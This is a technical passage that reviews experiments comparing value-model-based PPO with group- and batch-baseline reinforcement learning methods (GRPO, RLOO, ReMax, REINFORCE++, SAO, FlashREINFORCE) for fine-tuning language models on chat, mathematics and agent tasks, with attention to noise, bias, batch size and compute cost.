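Knowing that answers are short and scored once doesn't tell us how much noise reduction a trainer gives up by leaving out the value model. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows an example in which the first half of a response scored close to the whole. If that is typical, the reward is fairly predictable by the halfway point, and a good value model could remove a lot of noise from the second half.

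There is a further reason to prefer a group baseline here, which follows from how reward models learn. The usual training loss for a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big).$$

Adding the same prompt-dependent number $c(x)$ to both scores leaves this loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. In the ReMax experiments, rewards in a single small batch ranged from −14.25 to 7.25. Comparing responses to the same prompt cancels $c(x)$ exactly. A value model has to learn $c(x)$ for each prompt, and subtracting a batch average leaves it in the advantages.

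### The effect of lambda

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the case against bootstrapping by running PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on a Llama-7B policy trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. Reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

At $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward's weight at the first token falls to about 5% even in a 60-token response, though this setting is described as having minimal bias. At $\lambda=0.5$, the weight falls to 0.1% just ten tokens from the end.

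The test result is a reason to use the value model only as a baseline. It isn't evidence against value models in general, because the winning run also had one. The comparison of finished policies helps to answer the separate question of whether the value model is a good baseline.

### Win rates with and without a value model

For that comparison, Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on HH. Every method used the same reward model within each pairing of model and dataset. GPT-4 then compared the policies' responses to 1,000 test prompts with reference responses, which were the fine-tuning summaries for TL;DR and the human-preferred responses for HH.

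The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won. Vanilla PG is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and without clipping or the probability ratio, but it keeps the learned baseline. The moving-average version of REINFORCE subtracts the average of all past rewards, which is the same number for every prompt and token. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on stored preference pairs without reinforcement learning.

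| Method | Value model | Responses per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | no | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO | no | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | no | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla PG | yes | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | yes | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | no | none | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO's win rates by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, but the two methods differ in several ways. Switching from PPO to Vanilla PG, which kept the value model, added 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Replacing the value model with a moving average added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so those last gains are close to noise.

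The near tie between the moving average and the value model is the most useful result for someone deciding whether to train one. A moving average doesn't depend on the prompt or the text so far, so it should leave far more noise than a value model that works. Either the value model in these runs predicted poorly, or the noise it removed wasn't limiting training. Its explained variance within prompts would help show which.

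RLOO's lead suggests that noise did matter. With four responses per prompt, it beat the moving average by 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8 points. If gradients were already as stable as the argument assumes, a better baseline and more samples should have helped less. The results fit the narrower claim that bootstrapping is a poor way to reduce noise in short responses and sampling is a good one.

### Was the comparison fair to PPO?

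RLOO and PPO probably did not train on the same number of samples. Ahmadian and colleagues also test RAFT, a method that fine-tunes on the best of several responses, and note that RLOO with two responses per prompt uses half as many samples as RAFT with four at the same step count. The total therefore grows with the number of responses per prompt, and RLOO with four seems to have trained on four times as many samples as PPO.

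Comparing methods at equal samples would not be quite fair either, since a value model also uses compute. By the earlier operation counts, processing one response takes $14N$ per token without a value model and $22N$ with one. For each prompt, the total is $56N$ for RLOO with four responses, $28N$ for RLOO with two, and $22N$ for PPO or Vanilla PG. RLOO with two responses, the closest match, beat Vanilla PG by 3.8, 11.2 and 9.9 points with about 27% more operations and much less memory. This comparison is better evidence for leaving the value model out than the larger gap between RLOO and PPO.

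PPO probably ran with $\lambda$ below 1. In the earlier tests at $\lambda=1$, removing clipping and the ratio made little difference and, if anything, helped slightly. PPO at $\lambda=1$ should therefore have finished close to Vanilla PG, but the actual PPO run finished 20.3 points behind it on HH with Llama.

Other results also suggest that the PPO run on HH was weak. The Llama policy's responses averaged 16.5 tokens after PPO, compared with 39.1 after Vanilla PG and 60.6 after RLOO with four responses. DPO, which generates no new responses during training, beat PPO by almost 30 points. But PPO beat DPO by 10 points in the ReMax experiments, which used the same dataset and the newer Llama-2-7B. The models, test prompts and reference responses differed between the two studies, but a reversal this large suggests that PPO could have done much better on HH than it did in *Back to Basics*.

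Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and Vanilla PG and three for RLOO. They settled on the lowest, $10^{-6}$, for every method, so the extra option gave RLOO no advantage. Tuning PPO's learning rate this way doesn't replace tuning the value model's own learning rate or training the value model before the policy.

### ReMax against a stronger PPO

ReMax also treats the reward as a score for the whole response. Its baseline is the reward of the policy's greedy response, which takes the most likely token at every step. This baseline may differ from the average reward, and the difference adds noise to the gradient estimate but doesn't bias it.

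Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH with ReMax and PPO, using a KL coefficient of 0.1 for both, and the two reached similar rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ReMax policy beat the starting policy 81.4% of the time on 805 AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 78.3% for PPO and 68.3% for DPO. ReMax's lead over PPO is small enough to be sampling error. Even if the two methods tie, there is good reason to drop the value model, because ReMax saved nearly half the memory and ran faster.

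Their tests of REINFORCE without a baseline suggest that noise matters. Training diverged on a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, with rapidly growing gradients. On Llama-2-7B, it did not diverge, but it was unstable and rewards stayed low. Strong initialization evidently wasn't enough, and the policy still needed some correction for the level of the scores.

A larger demonstration used Mistral-7B and a 13-billion-parameter reward model. With 20,000 prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations, ReMax raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 92.78% to 94.78%. With 40,000, the win rate was only 92.80%. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimization, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. They did not run PPO for comparison, and each Mistral result came from a single seed. Still, if the reward model limits quality, a value model that speeds up optimization may only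 bring the policy to that limit sooner.

### Why a final reward is hard to learn from

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that needs less memory, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Another argument for GRPO is that it avoids training a value model, which would have to predict accurately at every token even though the reward arrives only at the last one.

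At $\lambda=1$, every prefix of a response has the same training target, the response's reward $R$. A batch of 512 responses with 200 tokens each contains more than 100,000 predictions to train but only 512 separate rewards. A value model can reduce much of its error by learning which prompts tend to score well, but a group baseline already supplies that information. Learning which partial responses lead to low rewards takes many responses that differ at the points that affect the reward. The TL;DR runs in *Back to Basics* gave the value model at most about 300,000 rewards.

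This makes accurate values slow to learn, but a value model can still learn them because the target is correct on average for every prefix. The case for leaving the value model out is therefore strongest for short training runs and weaker if a team can reuse a value model or train one in advance on stored responses.

### REINFORCE++ and the trouble with small groups

Hu and colleagues, who also train without a value model, object to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in a small group. The rewards that determine a response's advantage also determine the divisor, so the advantage estimate is biased. They add that if all the rewards in a group are similar, the divisor approaches zero and the advantage becomes very large.

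GRPO can give tiny differences in reward as much weight as large ones. In a group of $K$ responses, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$, or 1.73 for a group of four, but even a near tie can reach that limit. If four responses score 5.00, 5.00, 5.00 and 5.01, GRPO gives the last an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had scored 9. RLOO gives it 0.01 in the first case and 4 in the second. Because reward models produce continuous scores, near ties like this can turn their random errors into full-sized updates under GRPO.

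REINFORCE++ normalizes over the whole batch instead. Its basic version takes one response per prompt and normalizes the return-to-go at each token, KL penalty included:

$$\hat A_t=\frac{G_t-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(G)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(G)}.$$

With a batch of 1,024 or more, the mean and standard deviation barely depend on any one response, and the bias almost disappears. But a batch mean does not correct for differences between prompts. For harder tasks, Hu and colleagues therefore offer a second version that first subtracts the group mean, then normalizes over the batch.

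A 2025 test of the basic version on chat used a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, 20,000 prompts and a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. The scores are from the Chat-Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy one | 45.1 | 805 |

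REINFORCE++ tied with GRPO although it had the crudest baseline in the table. If every method went through the prompts equally often, REINFORCE++ also used a quarter as many responses as GRPO. Hu and colleagues found that GRPO moved away from the starting model faster, and they interpreted this as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model.

None of these runs had a value model, so they can't show that PPO would have done worse. They do suggest that a more precise prompt-level baseline brought little benefit in this setting. They also extend the evidence to longer answers, which matters because a value model can help more as responses get longer. The reward models in *Back to Basics* and *ReMax* had been trained on texts of at most 512 tokens, including the prompt.

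Hu and colleagues' evidence that small-group normalization causes overfitting comes from reasoning tasks. They trained on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and tested on the 2025 problems. GRPO reached 95.0% on the training problems but 0% on the new ones, or 0.4% with 16 attempts at each. REINFORCE++ with several responses per prompt reached 71.0% on the training problems and 2.5% on the new ones, or 40.0% with 16 attempts at each. A likely reason is that GRPO keeps making large updates on prompts the policy has almost mastered. If seven of eight responses are correct, the incorrect one still gets an advantage of −2.65.

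Thirty problems make an extreme test. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a much larger ablation, which found batch-level normalization only "slightly superior" to GRPO's. In their own comparison on mathematics problems that the policy solved with Python tools, the group-mean version of REINFORCE++ scored 24.1% and PPO scored 21.9%. Those tasks are long, so the result adds little to the case for leaving out the value model when training on short chat responses.

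### When a group baseline is unavailable or wasteful

RLOO and GRPO need several scored responses to each prompt. A log of user ratings usually has only one, and the trainer can't ask the same user to rate three more. If a reward model can score new responses, the trainer can generate a group from the logged prompts and ignore the old ratings. If the ratings themselves are the reward, the baseline can be a batch average, a running average, or a prediction from a prompt-only model or a value model. Logged responses also come from an older policy, so Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping is rarely needed may not apply to them.

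Expensive scores also make it hard to rate several responses per prompt. A team that can pay for 10,000 expert ratings can cover 10,000 prompts once or 2,500 prompts four times. A value model allows the first option, but it has to learn from those same 10,000 ratings. A small prompt-level predictor may be better because it has less to learn. Hu and colleagues recommend the single-response version of REINFORCE++, which trains no predictor, when several rewards per prompt are hard to obtain.

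Groups whose rewards are all equal also contribute nothing to RLOO's update. Such ties are rare with a reward model's continuous scores but common when a judge gives whole-number grades or a safety check returns pass or fail. With a value model, tied responses can still contribute. Suppose the policy passes a safety check on some prompt 90% of the time, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. An accurate value model predicts 0.9 before the first token, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.1 and each failure gets −0.9. With groups of four, RLOO gives every response zero advantage about 66% of the time and makes larger updates when the rewards differ. Both methods are correct on average, so ties don't bias RLOO, but they do mean it needs more samples. If every response to a prompt always earns the same reward, a value model doesn't help, because an accurate prediction also makes the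 advantage zero.

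## Long reasoning and agent tasks scored once: where a value model pays

An agent fixing a software bug may read files, run commands and revise code over dozens of turns before hidden tests return a single score. A short chat answer also gets a single score, but here tens of thousands of tokens can come before it. A long prefix can contain more information about how the attempt will end, so a value model can remove more noise. Each extra attempt for a group baseline also takes more compute to generate. Wei and colleagues measured how this affects the choice between PPO and GRPO. In their language-model runs, they trained both with the same policy objective at batch sizes from 4 to 4,096 responses, counting an agent's whole attempt as one response.

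### Alignment, noise and the crossover batch size

Comparing variance alone isn't enough to choose between a group baseline and a value model that bootstraps, because bootstrapping also changes the average update. Wei and colleagues measure bias and noise on a common scale by considering only the gradient's direction. The gradient's length matters much less because optimizers such as AdamW rescale each update.

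For a fixed policy, let $g$ be the true policy gradient and $\hat g$ the estimate from one response. Two numbers then describe an estimator, its alignment $c$ and its noise scale $\nu$:

$$c = \cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, g\big), \qquad \nu = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)}{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2}.$$

Alignment measures how closely the average gradient estimate matches the direction of the true gradient, and a larger batch can't improve it. Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has an alignment of 1. Its group mean includes the response's own reward, which shortens the average gradient without changing its direction. Bootstrapping from inaccurate value predictions changes the direction, so heavily bootstrapped PPO has a lower alignment.

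Averaging over a batch of $B$ responses divides the noise by $B$. The batch gradient then has an expected squared length of $\lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2(1+\nu/B)$, while its average component along $g$ stays at $c\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert$. Dividing that component by the typical length gives the cosine model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

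In small batches this is close to $c\sqrt{B/\nu}$, so four times as many responses double the cosine. In large batches it levels off at $c$. If PPO has both the lower alignment and the lower noise scale, GRPO overtakes it at

$$B^* = \frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-q}, \qquad q = \left(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\right)^2.$$

A negative result means that GRPO is better at every batch size.

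Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,600, heavily bootstrapped PPO has 0.90 and 400, and lightly bootstrapped PPO has 0.98 and 700. These numbers are invented. The table shows the expected cosine with the true gradient.

| Responses in the batch | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 512 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
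| 4,096 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 16,384 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 65,536 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped version at $(0.81\times1600-400)/0.19$, or about 4,700 responses, and the lightly bootstrapped version at about 21,000. Its lead over the lightly bootstrapped version can never exceed 0.02, which would probably be too small to notice in a training run. With $\lambda=1$, PPO also has an alignment of 1, so GRPO can catch up with it but not overtake it.

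Longer tasks can push the crossover higher. The gradient of a response is a sum of $H$ uncorrelated terms, one per action, so their mean squared sizes add. If the final reward lies between 0 and 1 and $C$ bounds the mean squared size of each term, the variance without a baseline is at most $CH$. The noise scale can therefore grow in proportion to length, as long as the true gradient doesn't shrink. If both methods' noise scales doubled in the example, the crossovers would double. The bound allows this growth but doesn't guarantee it, and it doesn't cover GRPO's group baseline or PPO's bootstrapped advantages.

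### A check on simulated control tasks

Wei and colleagues tested the account with small networks in two physics simulations: Pendulum, which swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, which moves a two-dimensional runner. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with one reward at the end. At saved checkpoints, they used about two million episodes to compute a nearly exact gradient. They estimated $c$ and $\nu$ from batches of 65,536 episodes and used them to predict the cosine in smaller batches. The median prediction error was 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah.

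GRPO's noise scale rose with episode length, from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200 in HalfCheetah. In Pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 in the shortest episodes, 256 in the middle ones and 65,536 in the longest. In the longest HalfCheetah episodes, PPO with lighter bootstrapping still led at a batch size of 65,536.

The value model's benefit was less consistent. In HalfCheetah, PPO had the lower alignment at every checkpoint from update 500 on, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, bootstrapping changed the gradient's direction, but the value model didn't reduce the noise scale.

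PPO with $\lambda=1$ scored within 0.004 of lightly bootstrapped PPO at every batch size, so light bootstrapping added almost nothing to a plain learned baseline. Predicting value was also easier here than it is for a language model, because these value models received the reward accumulated so far as an input, and a partial score is seldom available midway through a task such as fixing a bug.

### Results in mathematics and terminal tasks

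The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-3B to write solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal runs, Qwen3.5-4B issued commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns, with a limit of 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests scored the result. Both sets of runs used $\lambda = 1-1/(\alpha L)$, where $L$ is the response length. At the first token of a long response, the final reward has a weight of about 0.005% at $\alpha=0.1$, 14% at 0.5 and 51% at 1.5.

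The mathematics scores below are averages over five benchmarks, and the terminal-task scores are averages over Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite. Before this training, the models averaged 20.0 and 18.0.

| Task and responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
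| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting beat GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4, 1.9 at 16, and 0.8 at 256. Few teams train language models with batches of 4 or 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO tied with lightly bootstrapped PPO and beat the heavily bootstrapped version by 1 to 2 points. A team training on short mathematics problems with hundreds of responses per update can therefore expect little benefit from a value model.

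PPO's leads were larger in the terminal tasks, up to 5.9 points, and appeared at batch sizes that teams use, though all three methods tied at 2,048. These leads are the strongest evidence in favour of a value model for agents, but each entry comes from a single training run. The standard errors, between 0.5 and 0.9 points, cover only repeated evaluation of the finished policy, not variation between training runs. Both PPO settings were also compared with the same GRPO run at each batch size, so an unusually weak GRPO run would have inflated both leads. On 500 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ led by only 0.8 points at a batch size of 512, compared with 5.9 on the public benchmarks. PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ led by about 5 points on both, which makes its lead more believable.

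Some of PPO's lead may have come from how tasks were sampled for each batch. GRPO used groups of 16, so a batch of 128 attempts covered 8 tasks, while PPO's covered 128. Groups with identical rewards also gave GRPO no learning signal, and the trainer didn't replace them. Wei and colleagues checked how group size affected gradient direction in mathematics and the simulations, where 16 was close to the best choice for GRPO, but not on the terminal tasks.

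The value model also had the advantage of seeing hidden information, namely the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in terminal tasks. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues also trained a value model without this information. At the last token, the model with hidden information explained 97% of the variance in returns and the one without it explained 53%, yet the finished policies differed by at most 0.3 points on the benchmark average. The two value models predicted about equally well near the start of a response, so the extra accuracy may have come too late to affect many decisions. The researchers didn't repeat this test on terminal tasks, where seeing the hidden tests could matter much more.

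### What the lead cost in GPU-hours

In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ reached 33.8 with a batch of 128 and an estimated 91 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. GRPO needed a batch of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. The PPO figure leaves out about 50 GPU-hours that Wei and colleagues spent training the value model before the policy. Adding them brings PPO to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's total. A team could also spread those 50 hours over several runs, as Wei and colleagues did.

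At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO became the more efficient method, matching both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in the terminal runs, so a value model was worth training if it allowed a smaller batch. Once the batch was large enough for GRPO to match PPO, the value model added compute without improving results.

The GPU-hours are estimates for an efficient system, based on the highest generation throughput measured in a separate replay. They exclude idle GPUs and the sandboxes' processors. Every terminal run also made 200 updates, whatever its batch size, so GRPO's 342 GPU-hours went to four times as many attempts per update. GRPO with a batch of 128 could have made roughly 800 updates in a similar number of GPU-hours, and nobody knows how well it would have scored. All runs in a setting also used the same policy learning rate, although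 large batches often tolerate a higher one. The saving holds for the schedules that Wei and colleagues tested, with policies of 3 and 4 billion parameters, but a team with a different schedule should measure it again.

### One attempt per prompt

In asynchronous training, waiting for the slowest attempt in a group also makes the others stale. Suppose the trainer updates the policy once a minute, and one attempt takes a minute while another in its group takes nine. The first waits eight minutes, so it is eight policy versions older than necessary when the trainer uses it. With one attempt per prompt, each can go into a batch as soon as it finishes.

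*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, a method that uses a value model to supply the baseline that the group would have provided. The policy can change several times during one long attempt, so there is no single old policy to use in PPO's ratio. SAO instead divides each token's current probability by the probability recorded when the token was generated. If the ratio falls outside a fixed range, 0.7 to 6.0 in the mathematics runs, SAO leaves that token out of the update.

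For the value model, SAO makes two updates for each policy update, keeps the attention layers frozen and starts from extensive pretraining on value prediction. It also changes how GAE handles text that the policy didn't write. An agent's transcript alternates between its own tokens and tool output. SAO skips the output and connects the last token of one action, $a_{i,\text{end}}$, directly to the first token of the next:

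$$\delta = r + \gamma V(a_{i+1,\text{start}}) - V(a_{i,\text{end}}).$$

Hou and colleagues describe skipping tool output as filtering out the randomness of the environment, but some of it remains. Suppose an agent runs a test suite when its predicted chance of success is 0.4. Half the time the tests pass and the prediction rises to 0.7; otherwise they fail and it drops to 0.1. The last token of the command gets a residual of +0.3 or −0.3, although the command did not cause either result. These residuals average to zero, so they add noise without bias. Skipping does keep the trainer from using predictions made in the middle of tool output.

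Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. Every method used 128 responses per update, which SAO drew from 128 prompts and GRPO from 16. The model could use Python on the four mathematics benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs.

| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
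|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO, ordinary clipping | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | |
| GRPO, SAO's token filter | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

SAO beats ordinary GRPO by 20 points on BeyondAIME, but 16 of those points come from the token filter, which GRPO can use too. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its row in the table shows its last scores before the collapse. The value model and single attempts together added about 4 points on each mathematics benchmark and 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified. The coding gain is weak evidence by itself because SWE-bench Verified has only 500 bugs, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points.

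The two methods performed similarly for roughly the first 400 steps before SAO pulled ahead, so a short trial could miss its benefit. The comparison matches steps and responses but not compute, and SAO used extra compute for pretraining and for two value updates per batch. Hou and colleagues also report that SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. This shows that the method can run at large scale, but not that GRPO would have done worse there.

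### Values for each token or each turn

An agent's turns seem to be natural units for a value model. Turn-PPO, a 2026 method from Junbo Li and colleagues, estimates advantages by turn. Wei and colleagues cite it among earlier comparisons in which PPO did better than GRPO on multi-turn tasks. SAPO, described earlier, matched ordinary PPO with only one prediction before each turn.

Hou and colleagues got the opposite result. After 400 steps, training with a value for each token gave scores of 89.8 on AIME 2025 and 66.8 on BeyondAIME. Using the prediction at the last token of each turn gave 87.3 and 62.8, and averaging the predictions within each turn gave 85.8 and 60.5. They conclude that token-level values provide a finer training signal, which is plausible for turns with thousands of reasoning tokens.

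Both of their turn-level versions use a baseline that depends on what the policy writes in that turn, which makes the baseline invalid. Suppose a good turn raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. If the baseline is a prediction of 0.4 from before the turn, the turn's average advantage is +0.4. If it is an accurate prediction of 0.8 from the end of the turn, the average advantage is zero, and the policy gets no credit. Averaging the predictions within the turn removes part of the credit. The policies still improved, perhaps because the predictions were inaccurate. But the test doesn't rule out turn-level values predicted before the turn, as in SAPO.

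### Starting with an untrained value model

SAO's value model and the data for its pretraining are not public. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them. They first tested a version called LiSAO, which starts the value model from the policy's weights and trains it for only ten steps before the policy begins to change. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B on 128 responses per update. One task was ordinary mathematics, and the other allowed up to 16 turns with a Python interpreter. The scores are averages over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions.

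| | Mathematics, step 100 | Mathematics, step 500 | Python tool, step 100 | Python tool, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li2SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

When the policy began to change, LiSAO's value model had an explained variance of about −3 in mathematics and −5 with the Python tool, so the variance of its errors was about four and six times that of the returns. Explained variance rose to zero within about 25 more steps. Starting with $\lambda=1$ would have kept these errors from biasing the policy's updates, but they would still have added noise.

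In mathematics, LiSAO continued to fall further behind after explained variance turned positive, and was 11.1 points behind at step 200, so the bad start can't fully explain the gap. With a similar number of responses per update, Wei and colleagues found PPO slightly ahead of GRPO in mathematics. They trained their value model beforehand on about 3,200 responses, which took around half a GPU-hour. The model, response length and clipping also differed, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but they suggest that a modest amount of it may be enough for short problems.

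Li2SAO delays the use of the value model instead. It starts with eight responses per prompt and updates the policy with GRPO's advantages while the value model learns to predict how far each response's reward will be above or below the group mean. With this target, the value model can't reduce its error merely by recognizing easy prompts. The value model trains only on tokens after a successful and an unsuccessful response have diverged, and a small extra loss encourages it to rank successes above failures.

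Training switches to one response per prompt and GAE once the value model has, for ten steps in a row, explained more than 20% of the variation within groups at the end of responses and ranked more than 65% of pairs correctly. The switch came at step 142 in mathematics and step 137 with the Python tool. Afterwards, the value model has to predict the full reward again, including the difficulty of the prompt, which it had not been learning. EVPO, the earlier method that relies on explained variance, can instead switch back and forth.

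Li2SAO finished 3.4 points above GRPO in mathematics and 2.8 points above it with the Python tool. Those leads are poor evidence for the value model, because Li2SAO also used SAO's token filter and the GRPO runs did not. In mathematics, Li2SAO was already 7.4 points ahead at step 100, when both methods still computed the policy's advantages from groups of eight. The value model had no influence on the policy at that point, so the filter or chance must explain that lead. After Li2SAO switched to the value model, the lead grew to 10.4 points at step 200 and then shrank to 3.4 by the end. With the Python tool, the lead grew from 0.8 points before the switch to 2.8 at the end. That pattern fits a value model that helps across turns, but the differences are small for a test with 90 problems.

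### Single attempts without a value model

In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that single attempts don't need a value model. Like REINFORCE++, which Hu also led, the method uses the batch average as its baseline, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Two other choices keep training stable. FlashREINFORCE drops a whole attempt if the policy's probabilities for its tokens have moved too far, on average, since it was generated. It also averages the loss within each attempt before averaging across attempts, so a long failure doesn't count for more than a short one. Under the more common average over all tokens, the advantages carry a total weight of

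$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,T)}{\operatorname{mean}(T)},$$

where $T$ is the length of an attempt. Suppose a batch contains a success of 1,000 tokens and a failure of 3,000. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, but the weighted total is −0.25, because three quarters of the tokens belong to the failure. When Hu and colleagues switched a run to the token average, the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% in about 150 updates.

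In their most careful comparison, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with 128 responses per update. One run used one response to each of 128 prompts and the batch average, and the other used four responses to each of 32 prompts and the group average. The loss, the data and the age of the responses were the same. Across 30 evaluations in nearly 4,000 updates, the batch-average run scored 0.43 points higher on AIME problems, which is less than the usual change from one checkpoint to the next.

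The training data made a tie likely. Hu and colleagues used 1,460 problems that the starting policy solved between 20% and 80% of the time. This limited the differences in difficulty, so a batch average lost little by ignoring them. Each run also generated about 350 responses to every problem, so using more prompts per update hardly widened the range of problems. The batch average would be at a greater disadvantage on a mixture of trivial and nearly impossible tasks.

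The differences were larger in mathematics with a Python tool. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, FlashREINFORCE averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks after 800 steps, compared with 60.3 for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlashREINFORCE scored 37.0, compared with 30.3 for GRPO, whose policy had stopped using the tool. GRPO did not have the other two changes in these runs, so the gains can't all be attributed to the baseline. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, FlashREINFORCE solved 96.5% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 76.8% for GRPO, a figure the paper takes from other researchers.

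Hu and colleagues trained stably on single attempts without a value model. They did not train one for comparison, and they acknowledge that it could assign credit more precisely across turns. The closest evidence in favor of a value model is also weak. When Hou and colleagues replaced SAO's value model with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 79.8, compared with 97.3 with the value model. The starting policy had scored 80.4, so the run without the value model did not improve on this benchmark. This shows that one simple baseline was inadequate, but a batch average might have worked.

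Hou and colleagues' simulation of changing user preferences has the same gap. A judge rewarded one writing style and later switched to another, and SAO recovered faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. Old rewards kept that average too high after each switch. They did not test an average over only the current batch, which would not have this delay.

### What each comparison held fixed

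The last column gives the lead of the first method over the second, in points.

| Comparison | Same for both | Different, besides the baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO on terminal tasks, Wei and colleagues | Policy objective, responses per update, number of updates | Tasks per update, hidden inputs, value pretraining | 2.9 to 5.9 at batches of 128 and 512; −0.4 to 0.2 at 2,048 |
| SAO and GRPO with its filter, Hou and colleagues | Token filter, responses per update | Prompts per update, waiting for groups, compute | 2.8 to 4.3 |
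| LiSAO and GRPO, Bai and colleagues | Data, responses per update, limit on staleness | Clipping, prompts per update, compute | −1.7 in mathematics, 1.4 with a tool |
| Batch and group average, Hu and colleagues | Loss, data, responses per update, staleness | Prompts per update | 0.4, with no value model on either side |

Each comparison that includes a value model also changes the number of prompts per update, so a lead for PPO or SAO may come partly from covering more prompts. FlashREINFORCE does that without a value model. A cleaner experiment would use one attempt per prompt throughout, with the same token filter, loss averaging and starting policy. One run would subtract a value model's prediction at $\lambda=1$, and another would subtract the batch average. Plotting the difference between them against total GPU-hours, including value pretraining, would show how much a learned baseline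 helps. A third run with $\lambda$ below 1 would show whether bootstrapping adds anything. On multi-turn tasks, each version needs several training seeds and well over 400 steps, since SAO's lead over GRPO took that long to appear.

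## Toxicity penalties and other dense rewards: what a value model adds

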